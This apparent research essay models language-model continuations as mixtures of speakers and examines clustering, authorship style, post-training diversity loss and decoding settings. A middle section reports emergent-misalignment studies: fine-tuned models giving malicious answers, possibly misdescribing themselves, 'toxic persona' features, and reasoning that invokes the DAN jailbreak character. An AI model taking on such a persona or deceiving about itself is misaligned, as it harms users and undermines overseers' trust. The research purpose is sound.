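p(x) = Σₖ πₖ · N(x | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here x is the list of features for one continuation, πₖ is the share of continuations in cluster k, μₖ is the cluster's average, and Σₖ describes how features vary together within the cluster. The fitted model gives each continuation a probability of belonging to each cluster.

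More clusters always fit better, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for every adjustable number in the model:

BIC = m · ln n − 2 · ln L

where m is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of continuations, L is the probability of the data under the fitted model, and the lowest BIC wins. With ten features, each extra cluster adds 66 adjustable numbers. For 500 continuations, this costs about 410 points, so the extra cluster has to raise ln L by 205 to be worth including.

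BIC can still select several clusters when there is only one speaker. If a writer is usually brief but occasionally goes on at length, the distribution of lengths has a long tail, and two bell curves may fit it better than one. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) used a Gaussian mixture and BIC to cluster human and AI participants in discussions by how they spoke. The researchers had assigned each of the 67 AI agents a supportive or contrarian persona, so they could count how many agents with each persona fell into each cluster. Someone studying unlabelled continuations could similarly mix in texts from assigned personas and see whether the clustering recovers those personas.

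The conversation partner should stay the same throughout. *SPASM* (2026) simulates dialogues between a client with an assigned persona and a responder. Dialogues by the same persona differed more when the two sides ran on different models, while the distances between personas hardly changed. Some of the spread within a persona therefore depended on which models were used.

### Predicting the second half from the first

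Clustering will divide almost any data, so the researcher also needs to check whether the differences between clusters persist through a text. One test is to fit the clusters on only the first half of each text and use them to predict features of the second half.

In the earlier example, personas A and B say yes 90 and 10 per cent of the time, and the single speaker says yes half of the time. If each conversation has ten answers, a researcher can sort conversations by whether the first five are mostly yes. This produces two groups of equal size in both cases. With A and B, the last five answers contain an average of 4.5 yeses in one group and 0.5 in the other. With the single speaker, the average is 2.5 in both groups, so the sorting does not help predict the later answers.

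Pólya's urn would pass this test, and so would any model that copies its own earlier text. Copying becomes a less likely explanation if the researcher sorts samples by some features and predicts others. For example, the model can't simply be repeating itself if speakers who mention a night shift early on later express particular views about hospital parking.

Topic and genre are the most obvious confounds, since both usually stay the same to the end of a text, whoever is speaking. The researcher could compare only continuations on the same topic, but this would also remove some of the real difference between speakers, since programmers are more likely than biology teachers to take "bugs" to mean software faults. Length also affects measurements of style, because long texts repeat more of their vocabulary than short ones and give steadier averages. The researcher should therefore cut all the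 texts to the same number of words before measuring.

*Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025) attempts to sort generated text into personas without assigned labels. It reports a mean silhouette score of 0.58, where 1 means tight, well-separated clusters and 0 means touching clusters. About 12 per cent of observations fell in regions where clusters overlapped. One session alternated between an "Emotional Resonator" and a "Reflective Observer" every 12 to 15 cycles. These results are weak evidence of separate speakers, because moods or styles could produce the same clusters, and a session that keeps switching would do badly on a test of whether a character persists.

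### How well style identifies an author

Forensic linguists and computer scientists have long tried to tell from style whether two texts share an author. One of their tools, LUAR, is a network trained on millions of Reddit posts to give similar embeddings to texts by the same person. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, applied it to posts by 50 bloggers. With five posts combined on each side of the comparison, similarity averaged 0.756 for the same author and 0.626 for different authors.

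The gap of 0.13 is small, but it was enough for fairly reliable judgements when Sawant combined five posts. A pair by the same author then scored higher than a pair by different authors 96 per cent of the time, compared with only 76 per cent for single posts. If the scores are bell-shaped and equally spread out, 76 per cent means that the average scores for the two kinds of pair are about one standard deviation apart. Two bell curves that close together merge into a single hump, so a researcher who plotted the similarities between single posts would see no sign that some pairs shared an author.

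An unlabelled continuation is like a single post, because the researcher can't combine five continuations by the same speaker without already knowing which ones they are. Much longer continuations would help, as long as the model keeps to one speaker in each.

Simpler features did worse. Similarity in the use of 60 function words was 0.742 for the same author and 0.695 for different authors. Sawant also had a language model list five style traits for each author. Repeated lists for the same author had an average overlap of 0.22 (the traits in both lists divided by the traits in either). Two lists of five that share two traits would score 0.25. Sorting speakers by traits that a model picks afresh each time would therefore add a lot of noise, so it would be safer to fix the questions in advance.

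Generated text needs a different similarity threshold from human writing. Sawant had the post-trained model Qwen 3 32B imitate the bloggers, using samples of their writing or a summary of their style. The imitations had an average similarity of about 0.5 to the bloggers' real posts, lower than the figure for two unrelated bloggers. Imitations of the same blogger scored 0.932 against each other, and imitations of different bloggers scored 0.858. By a threshold set on human writing, they would all count as one author's work. Even so, a same-blogger pair scored higher than a different-blogger pair 92 per cent of the time. The imitations therefore did differ by blogger, but the differences were small compared with the style they all shared.

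The opening of a text can also reveal its author. In a side test, Sawant prompted the model with the first sentence of a blogger's real post instead of a neutral summary, without asking it to imitate anyone. A second model judged that the blogger could have written 50 per cent of the results, up from 22 per cent with the summary. The first half of a continuation could affect the style of the second half in the same way, even if the model has inferred nothing else about the speaker.

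### Why post-trained models vary less

Post-trained models gave less varied replies than base models in every pair that Kang and colleagues list. One explanation is that post-training narrows the posterior over personas, leaving little uncertainty about who is speaking. The alternative is that post-training lowers entropy across all of the model's choices, whoever is speaking.

The size of the drop in entropy after post-training helps to separate uncertainty about the speaker from sampling noise. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, here in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Uncertainty about which of K possible speakers is speaking adds at most ln K nats to the entropy of a continuation, however long it is, or 13.8 nats for a million equally likely speakers. Qwen2.5-14B's perplexity on its own Reddit replies fell from 16.5 to 2.8 after post-training. If we assume plain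 sampling and use perplexity to estimate entropy, this is a drop of 1.8 nats per token, or 89 nats over a 50-token reply. Removing all uncertainty about which of the million speakers is speaking would account for less than a sixth of that drop.

Most of the loss must therefore come from replies becoming more predictable once the speaker is known, unless every passing mood counts as a separate speaker. A change of persona could still contribute. The base model may write as many rambling strangers, while the post-trained model always writes as an assistant with stock phrases. Replies would then be more predictable on average even if the model's imitation of any particular stranger had not changed. To test this, a researcher could give both models the same long text by one person and compare how predictable their continuations are.

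Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of output diversity through the stages of training. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using the same sampling settings for each version. The Vendi score, which measures diversity, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the fully post-trained versions.

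From the base model to the version that reasons before answering, a measure of lexical variety in the stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A uniform loss of entropy should have reduced both. A model that has settled on one author would probably tell similar stories in varied words, although the base model's low lexical score might partly reflect repetitive text.

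The training data mattered as well. The first stage of post-training teaches the model to reproduce example answers. When these came from just two other language models, Olmo lost 62 per cent of its variety in meaning. A second version, which continued from the first with examples from a wider range of sources, showed a loss of only 38 per cent at the end of its own first stage. Versions that skipped this stage and went straight to reinforcement learning lost 7 per cent on average. If the network learns who is likely to be speaking from whoever wrote the examples, having fewer writers should narrow the range of speakers. But it would also reduce the number of ways the model learns to solve a maths problem, which has little to do with persona.

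Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct outputs, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on one set of programming problems.

Entropy can also fall where no character is involved. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the entropy of a model's output on 40 problems with checkable solutions fell from 0.227 nats after one pass through the example answers to 0.120 after nearly six. Longer training on the same examples made the model more certain, and it's hard to see how doubts about the speaker could explain this.

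Post-training probably both removes speakers and reduces sampling noise, in proportions that depend on the task. Questions about values would be the best place to look for lost speakers, but Olmo's results on them are ambiguous. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78 per cent of its variety in meaning, yet its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was expressing several points of view or was incoherent. Comparing the two halves of each answer would help, since a speaker with a point of view should hold it throughout.

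### Models that are misaligned only some of the time

Emergent misalignment, described earlier in models trained to write insecure code, is a useful test case because the supposed second speaker is easy to recognise. The fine-tuned models give malicious or dangerous answers in only some samples. A separate, malicious character may be speaking in those samples, or one erratic character may be speaking in all of them and misbehaving occasionally.

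Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow sets of harmful examples and asked each resulting model 350 questions. For every model, more questions drew at least one harmful answer in ten runs than drew one in a single run. For the model trained on insecure code, the ten-run share was 65 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of a harmful answer to every question in each run would be enough to produce this. Persona uncertainty and sampling noise both fit the results, because each run supplies only one answer to each question.

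The same models were also shown descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which they resembled more. Models trained on risky financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned system in 96 to 100 per cent of trials. If those choices were accurate, the misaligned persona was present in nearly every run and must have produced many of the harmless answers too. Most of the variation in harmfulness would then occur within one persona.

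Models trained on insecure code, security or legal data picked the aligned system every time, though they gave harmful answers to between 65 and 97 per cent of the questions over ten runs. A malicious character might lie about itself, or being asked to choose might bring out a different character from the one that gave the harmful answers. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that training may have changed the traits behind harmful behaviour but not those behind self-description, in which case the model would have no single coherent persona.

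The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for counting one as misaligned, so it isn't the probability of a misaligned persona. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with similar overall rates often had very different mixes of these behaviours. If fine-tuning only changed how often one particular misaligned persona appeared, versions of the same model with equal overall rates should misbehave in the same ways. The different mixes could come from several misaligned personas or from changes in separate habits.

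### Finding the persona in the activations

Sorting by text could miss a character who happens to be giving a harmless answer. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead examined the network's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that became most active after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice. Then they artificially added each one to see what it did.

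Ten features had strong effects on misalignment. Increasing the strongest, called a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for sarcasm, deception and similar traits in four open-weight models. Increasing individual features made at most 62 per cent of answers misaligned. The other answers may have been fine because a toxic character often gives ordinary answers, or because increasing a feature only makes the character more likely to appear.

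Wang and colleagues averaged the features' activity over many answers, which is enough to tell a misaligned model from an aligned one. To sort individual samples, a researcher would record the features' activity during the first half of each answer and check whether it predicts what happens in the second half, including in answers that begin harmlessly.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving incorrect advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character users invented to get around safety rules. Models rewarded for correct advice did this on far fewer prompts. A researcher could group the samples by the character named in the reasoning and compare the answers, but the name would influence the answer even if the model had produced it by chance.

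Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 assigned personas, ten times per question. After training on insecure code, the consistency of each persona's repeated answers fell by an average of 75 per cent. They measured consistency as the inverse of the standard deviation, so a 75 per cent fall means the answers were four times as spread out. Training on secure code lowered consistency by 60 per cent, which means much of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general.

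After training on secure code, however, most of the answers that varied did so by only one point on the six-point scale, while after training on insecure code they often varied by two or more. For 109 of GPT-4o's 3,000 combinations of persona and question, the highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart after training on insecure code, compared with two combinations after secure code and none before fine-tuning. The persona was fixed in all of these runs, so a misaligned sample could come from a single character that has become unstable rather than from a second one.

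### Whether the misaligned character persists

The forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* proposes another test. If the model is inferring a role, the share of misaligned answers should rise when the training data violates norms more openly, whereas random damage would produce uniform noise. Such a rise would rule out random damage, but not a single erratic character, which could also misbehave more often after worse training.

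Following one conversation over several questions would be more informative than comparing separate runs, as Weckauff and colleagues did. Separate runs can't distinguish uncertainty about the persona from a single character who misbehaves at random. Suppose a malicious persona has a probability of 0.25 and gives misaligned answers 80 per cent of the time, while the ordinary assistant never does, so 20 per cent of first answers are misaligned. After one misaligned answer, the speaker must be the malicious persona, and the next answer is misaligned with probability 0.8. After one harmless answer, the probability of the malicious persona falls to about 0.06, and the next answer is misaligned with probability 0.05. For a single character who misbehaves at random 20 per cent of the time, the probability would be 0.2 in both cases.

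The second question should be unrelated to the first, so that the model can't simply continue the topic. The experimenter should also insert the same misaligned first answer into conversations with the original model, before fine-tuning. If the original model then becomes just as malicious, the answer's text is enough to cause the effect, and persistence is weak evidence about what fine-tuning did. If only the fine-tuned model stays malicious, it probably gives more weight to a character who would write such things. To check that the fine-tuned model isn't copying the tone of the last answer, the experimenter could attribute that answer to someone else, as in the earlier test with a third person.

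## What temperature and truncation do to a mixture of speakers

In the last example, a fine-tuned model gave a misaligned first answer 20 per cent of the time. If a single token determines whether the answer is misaligned, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts that rate to 6 per cent without changing the network. Anyone who estimates how common a speaker is by counting samples will therefore get a result that depends partly on the decoding settings, which don't affect all speakers equally.

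### How the settings work

The network gives each possible next token x a probability p(x). A temperature of T replaces it with

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ_v p(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to one. As T approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding, and as T grows, all tokens become equally likely.

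Truncation chooses a set V of allowed tokens, gives every other token a probability of zero, and rescales the rest:

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ_{v∈V} p(v)

The methods differ in how they choose V. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k set to 10. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It therefore allows more tokens when the network is less certain. Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least some fixed fraction as probable as the top one. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced it and recommends a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

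None of these formulas has a term for the speaker. By the time they apply, the network has already added the speakers' probabilities together.

### Why a minority speaker can become the majority

Suppose one persona, with weight 0.7, always opens a letter with "Hello", and another, with weight 0.3, always opens with "Dear". At a temperature of 0.5, the first persona's share of the letters rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. Low temperature seems to favour the more probable speaker here only because that speaker also has the more probable token.

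Suppose the letter comes from either a poet, with a weight of 0.6, or a clerk, with a weight of 0.4. The poet has six equally likely openings, each with a probability of 0.1, and the clerk always writes "Dear". At a temperature of 0.5, the poet's six tokens contribute 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and the clerk's one token contributes 0.16, so the clerk writes 73 per cent of the letters. Nucleus sampling with p set to 0.6 keeps "Dear" and two of the poet's openings, which gives the clerk 67 per cent.

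| Setting | Openings kept | Clerk's share of letters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 7 | 0.40 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Temperature 2 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.3 | 1 | 1.00 |

If the speakers share no opening tokens, temperature changes a speaker's weight w_z to something proportional to

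w_z^(1/T) · Σ_x p(x | z)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the second factor is the chance that two independent draws from the same speaker give the same token. This is 1 for the clerk and 1/6 for the poet. Low temperature therefore favours predictable speakers as well as common ones, while high temperature favours speakers with varied openings.

Speakers usually share many of their words, which makes the effect less obvious. The teacher, the programmer and the teenager had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 71 per cent of their continuations opened with "Yes". If the only other opening is "No", a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "Yes" to 86 per cent. After a "Yes", the teacher's probability is still 0.76, because the network's calculation doesn't depend on how the program drew the token. But "Yes" appears more often, so the teacher's average probability after one token, across runs, rises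 from 0.6 to 0.68, and the teenager's falls from 0.1 to 0.06.

Under plain sampling, these averages would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.1. This is the martingale property, which Falck and colleagues tested. A perfectly Bayesian network can fail their test if the experimenter changes the temperature.

Temperature also distorts the correlation between answers, which is the main statistical sign of a mixture. Personas A and B are equally likely and say yes 90 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. The first answer is yes half of the time at any temperature above zero. After a yes, the chance of another is 0.82 under plain sampling, 0.95 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.68 at a temperature of 2. The corresponding correlations between the two answers are 0.64, 0.91 and 0.36. Someone who sampled at 0.5 would think the speakers were much more consistent than they are. Low temperature would produce the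 same inflated correlation in Pólya's urn, so it also makes self-imitation look more like a stable character.

Lowering the temperature and attributing the remaining variation to personas doesn't work, because a low temperature removes rare speakers along with sampling noise.

### Sharpening whole texts

Suppose instead that the poet, still with a weight of 0.6, always opens with "O" but then has ten equally likely ways to finish the letter. The clerk, with a weight of 0.4, always writes the same letter. At a temperature of 0.5, the poet's share rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.692. Lowering the temperature now increases the poet's share, even though the poet is still less predictable than the clerk, because all of the poet's variety comes after the first token.

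Squaring the probabilities of whole letters gives a very different result. Each of the poet's ten letters has a probability of 0.06, so together they contribute 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036, while the clerk's single letter contributes 0.16. The poet's share falls to 0.184.

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the usual token-by-token temperature scaling "myopic". In their example, a model gives "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" a probability of 0.3 each, and irrelevant answers the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature to suppress the irrelevant answers also makes "close door" less likely, because the two "tap" options share a first token with a probability of 0.6. A low temperature applied to whole answers would keep the three options equally likely. To approximate this, Shih and colleagues fine-tune the model on text weighted by its whole-sequence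 probability.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write the difference as a matter of when to add up the possible futures. With α = 1/T, the weight of the next token is

- (Σ p(whole text))^α under token-level temperature,
- Σ p(whole text)^α when whole texts are raised to a power,

where both sums run over all the texts that could follow from that token. Token-level temperature favours tokens with many moderately likely futures, while the whole-text version favours tokens with a few very likely ones.

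Neither method sharpens the speakers' weights directly. Squaring the weights 0.6 and 0.4 and renormalizing would give the poet 0.692. Token-level temperature happens to give the same value here because each speaker has only one opening.

Lowering the temperature can make the output more varied. In the version with ten endings, the entropy of the letters rises from 2.05 nats at a temperature of 1 to 2.21 at a temperature of 0.5, equivalent to going from 7.8 equally likely letters to 9.1. This happens because the lower temperature makes the poet more likely to be selected but leaves the poet's ten endings equally likely.

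Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, found a similar effect in a model that writes two binary tokens. One first token, with probability 0.51, makes the second almost a coin flip, while the other, with probability 0.49, makes it 99 per cent predictable. Lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the entropy slightly, from 1.053 to 1.077 nats. Mattei and Loureiro suggest that this could happen whenever an early token strongly affects how uncertain later tokens are, and a mixture of predictable and unpredictable speakers would meet that condition. They leave open whether the effect matters in real language models.

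Sampling whole texts in proportion to a power of their probability takes a lot of computation, because the program can't sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by generating a passage, picking a random position, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version based on the probabilities of both versions. They report that on several reasoning tests, this brings base models close to the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) cites their estimate that the method takes about 8.8 times as much computation as standard sampling on a set of maths problems.

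The gains are less clear elsewhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried the method on competition maths problems with the base model Qwen3-4B. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10 per cent with or without it. Across all the competition problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, and the share with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent. The experiments didn't look at speakers, but repetitive text is very predictable, so we'd expect more of it from a method that favours the clerk.

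### Words that no plausible speaker would use

Another problem with high temperature is that it shifts probability to unsuitable tokens, which make up most of the vocabulary at any point in a text. Suppose ten sensible tokens share 99.9 per cent of the probability, and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.1 per cent. Each unsuitable token remains very unlikely at higher temperatures, but there are so many that their combined share rises to about 15 per cent at a temperature of 1.5 and 69 per cent at 2.

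In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for random numbers at several temperatures. At a temperature of 2, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's replies included strings of nonsense after the number, but the other five models' replies did not. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on school maths problems without truncation, and its accuracy fell from 17.5 per cent at a temperature of 1 to zero at 1.5. A wider range of human speakers might include more people who are bad at maths, but some of them would still get problems right.

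Truncation can remove these tokens, but the result depends on whether it is applied before or after temperature. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the prompt says that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The network gives "light" a probability of 98.3 per cent, and a temperature of 3 reduces this to 34.4 per cent. Min-p sampling then removes most of the alternatives, leaving "light" with 80.9 per cent and "sunlight" with 19.1 per cent. If the program had applied the same min-p rule first, only "light" would have remained, and the temperature would have had no effect.

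Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, point out that the first human evaluation of min-p applied temperature after truncation, and the second applied it before. Researchers who report only "temperature 1.5, min-p 0.1" have therefore not fully specified how they sampled. Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that min-p improves quality or diversity compared with other methods.

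Even plain sampling occasionally draws an unsuitable token. If each token had a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsuitable, 18 per cent of 200-token texts would contain at least one. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the problem to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high. When they sampled from GPT-2 Large without truncation, the text had a higher perplexity than human writing, but they could bring it close to the human level by adjusting p in nucleus sampling. Kang and colleagues found the same excess perplexity in newer base models. If the tail causes this excess, it isn't evidence that the mixture contains too many speakers.

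### When truncation removes a rare speaker

An influential account of truncation treats the tail as a mixture component of its own. In 2022, Hewitt, Manning and Liang, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, proposed writing the network's next-token distribution as

P_model = λ · P_true + (1 − λ) · Q

P_true is the distribution of real text, Q is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Training heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears, so the model gives every word at least a little. Truncation is meant to remove Q and keep every word that has some probability under P_true.

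This formula resembles the mixture of speakers, with Q as an extra speaker who picks words at random. But each speaker stays the same throughout a text, while the smoothing component applies separately at every token. A text by an ordinary speaker can therefore contain a few random words.

If the account is right, truncation brings the output closer to real text. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. But Hewitt and colleagues note that no rule that removes any words can be certain of keeping all the genuine ones, because a word's true probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. In one of their examples, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so nucleus sampling with p set to 0.95 never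 produces "My name was".

Truncation can also remove a rare speaker, depending on how predictable the other speakers' next token is. Suppose 97 per cent of the people who might answer a question start with "Yes", and the other 3 per cent are Scots who start with "Aye". Nucleus sampling at 0.95 and min-p sampling with a fraction of 0.05 both remove the Scots completely. If the majority had instead spread their answers evenly over a hundred other openings, "Aye" would be the most probable token, and both rules would keep it.

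Truncation applies at every token, so it can also remove a rare speaker who begins like everyone else. If a Scot's first distinctive word would come at the twentieth token, the program may discard it and choose a word that the majority would use. The missing word then makes the Scot less likely in the network's later predictions, even though the program had ruled that word out, so the text can change from one speaker's to another's partway through.

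Speakers who differ from the majority only in small preferences are harder for truncation to remove. For example, one speaker might use "but" in 60 per cent of the places where it would fit, while others use it in 40 per cent. Both "but" and its alternatives are too probable to discard, and after enough of these choices the network can assign a fairly high probability to one speaker. Truncation should therefore eliminate dialects and unusual opinions more readily than minor habits of style. Finding few distinct speakers in truncated samples doesn't show that the network represents only a few.

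### Whether an odd word changes the speaker

Sampling an odd token may also shift the mixture toward a different speaker. Suppose an ordinary writer has a weight of 0.999 and would use some strange word once in a million times, while an incoherent writer has a weight of 0.001 and would use it once in a hundred. After the word appears, Bayes' rule gives the incoherent writer a probability of 91 per cent.

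That inference is correct under plain sampling, where the strange word is rare and usually comes from the incoherent writer. At a high temperature, the word appears far more often because the program has flattened the probabilities, but the network still infers the same thing from it. If the network then continues as the incoherent writer would, decoding noise has produced variation between personas. Someone sorting the samples later would find a group of texts by a recognisable speaker, many of which exist only because of the temperature setting.

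The strange word should raise the incoherent writer's weight less if it comes after a long coherent passage. If the passage had already reduced that weight to one in a million, the word would raise it only to about 1 per cent. The inferred speaker could also be another language model, because training data can include model-written text, and an odd word might suggest a badly configured model.

Text may also deteriorate after an odd word because the network was never trained on such mistakes, which is the explanation given in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. Once it draws a random word, it has no counts for the new sequence, so it draws another random word, and the text becomes nonsense. A 5-gram model doesn't infer who is speaking, so deterioration alone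 isn't evidence that the network has switched to an incoherent speaker.

Holtzman and colleagues print a sample in which GPT-2 continues a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With plain sampling, a professor with an improbable name tells Sky News that the creatures say "Lunch, marge", then complains that they don't say what the lunch is. The odd words clearly affected what came next. The content stopped making sense, but the genre and the type of speaker stayed the same, since the text is still a news story quoting a scientist, though one example doesn't show how often this happens.

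A researcher could insert the same strange word by hand into many otherwise ordinary texts and continue each one by plain sampling. If the network has inferred a new speaker, the continuations should be coherent but in a different character, and should show other traits of that character. If the word has only taken the network outside familiar text, its predictions should get worse without any consistent change in character. As in the earlier tests, attributing the word to someone else would help to tell these two cases apart.

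### Comparing five decoding settings

Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, measured how much the choice of sampling settings affects variety. They took 500 story prompts from Reddit, each with ten stories by people, and had four models each write ten stories per prompt under each of five settings, for a total of 100,000 stories. The settings were temperatures of 0.7 and 1.2, nucleus sampling at 0.9, top-k sampling with k at 40, and typical sampling, which selects tokens about as surprising as the next token is on average, given the network's probabilities.

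For every set of ten stories, they calculated how much the stories differed in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, which gave three diversity scores per prompt. They then took the smallest convex shape that contains the scores for all the prompts, which they call a credal set, and compared the shape for each model and setting with the one for human writers.

The base model Gemma-2B at a temperature of 0.7 matched human variation best, scoring 0.434, where 1 is perfect. At 1.2, it scored 0.212. The post-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored higher at the higher temperature, with 0.196 at 0.7 and 0.409 at 1.2. So no single temperature makes all models vary as people do.

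They also divided the variance in the diversity scores into differences between settings and differences between prompts:

| Model | Between settings | Between prompts | Settings' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B (base) | 0.233 | 0.091 | 72.0% |
| GPT2-XL (base) | 0.137 | 0.074 | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (post-trained) | 0.229 | 0.224 | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B (post-trained) | 0.081 | 0.124 | 39.4% |

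Garces Arias and colleagues call the settings' share epistemic, which is an unusual use of the word. The 72 per cent figure means that Gemma's level of diversity depended more on the decoding setting than on the prompt. It isn't the proportion of the differences between Gemma's stories that decoding causes, because the calculation uses one set of diversity scores for each group of ten stories and doesn't separate out the differences between individual stories.

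The share also depends on which settings the experimenters compared, just as an intraclass correlation depends on which personas they choose. Five temperatures between 0.95 and 1.05 would presumably have given a much lower share. Since nobody recorded who was speaking in each story, the settings that produced more varied stories could have produced more speakers, or the same speakers with more varied plots.

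### Variation at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the program makes no random draws, yet the same prompt can still give different texts. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order often depends on how many requests the server is processing together. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch of requests, but the same prompt can be processed in a different batch each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argue this is a common cause of the variation users see.

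These differences are tiny, so they change the output only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. Once one token differs, the rest of the text can diverge completely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone and in four different batches. Three of the batches gave the same output as the prompt alone, while the output from a batch of eight identical prompts differed from the 58th token onward. This shows that batching can change the text, but not how often it does.

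Other changes to the computation have similar effects. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du and Khan, 2026) found that switching between number formats changed the output for 49 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the test. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences even when requests were sent one at a time, because the server sometimes reused stored results from earlier text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found almost no variation in accuracy across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size when using 32-bit numbers, which have smaller rounding errors.

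Rounding may be why GPT-4o's answers still varied at a very low top-p in the number-guessing game. It could also change which persona appears. If "Hello" and "Dear" were almost exactly tied, rounding could give one user a letter from the first persona and another user a letter from the second. The letters would then come from different personas, even though the cause was numerical.

Repeated runs at temperature zero can't measure the speakers' weights. If two speakers had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and each had only one possible opening, the second speaker would never appear. If the weights were almost equal, such as 0.5001 and 0.4999, the split would depend on how the server batched the requests. A difference between runs that begins at the 58th token is less likely to involve a new speaker than one that begins at the first, because the first 57 tokens have usually revealed something about the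 speaker.

### Changing the settings before or after the speaker is revealed

Most experiments use one setting for the whole continuation, so changing the temperature affects both who speaks and how they speak. A researcher could separate the two by changing the setting partway through. For example, the prompt might be a form that asks for the writer's job and then a letter about hospital parking charges. A base model would fill in the job as a single word and then write the letter.

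In the first half of the experiment, the researcher changes the temperature only for the job and uses plain sampling for the letter. Suppose the job is teacher, programmer or student, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that their sentences average 20, 14 and 8 words. Suppose also that the average sentence length varies between letters by the same writer with a variance of 16. The mixture reading then predicts the following:

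| Temperature for the job | Teacher | Programmer | Student | Between-speaker variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 8.1 | 24.1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 16.2 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 21.1 | 37.1 |

If a single noisy speaker writes all the letters and names a job at random, the total variance should be the same in every row, because the temperature would change the mix of jobs without changing the letters. But a single speaker who names a job and then plays the part consistently would match the mixture's predictions, so the researcher should also measure traits that the job doesn't obviously imply.

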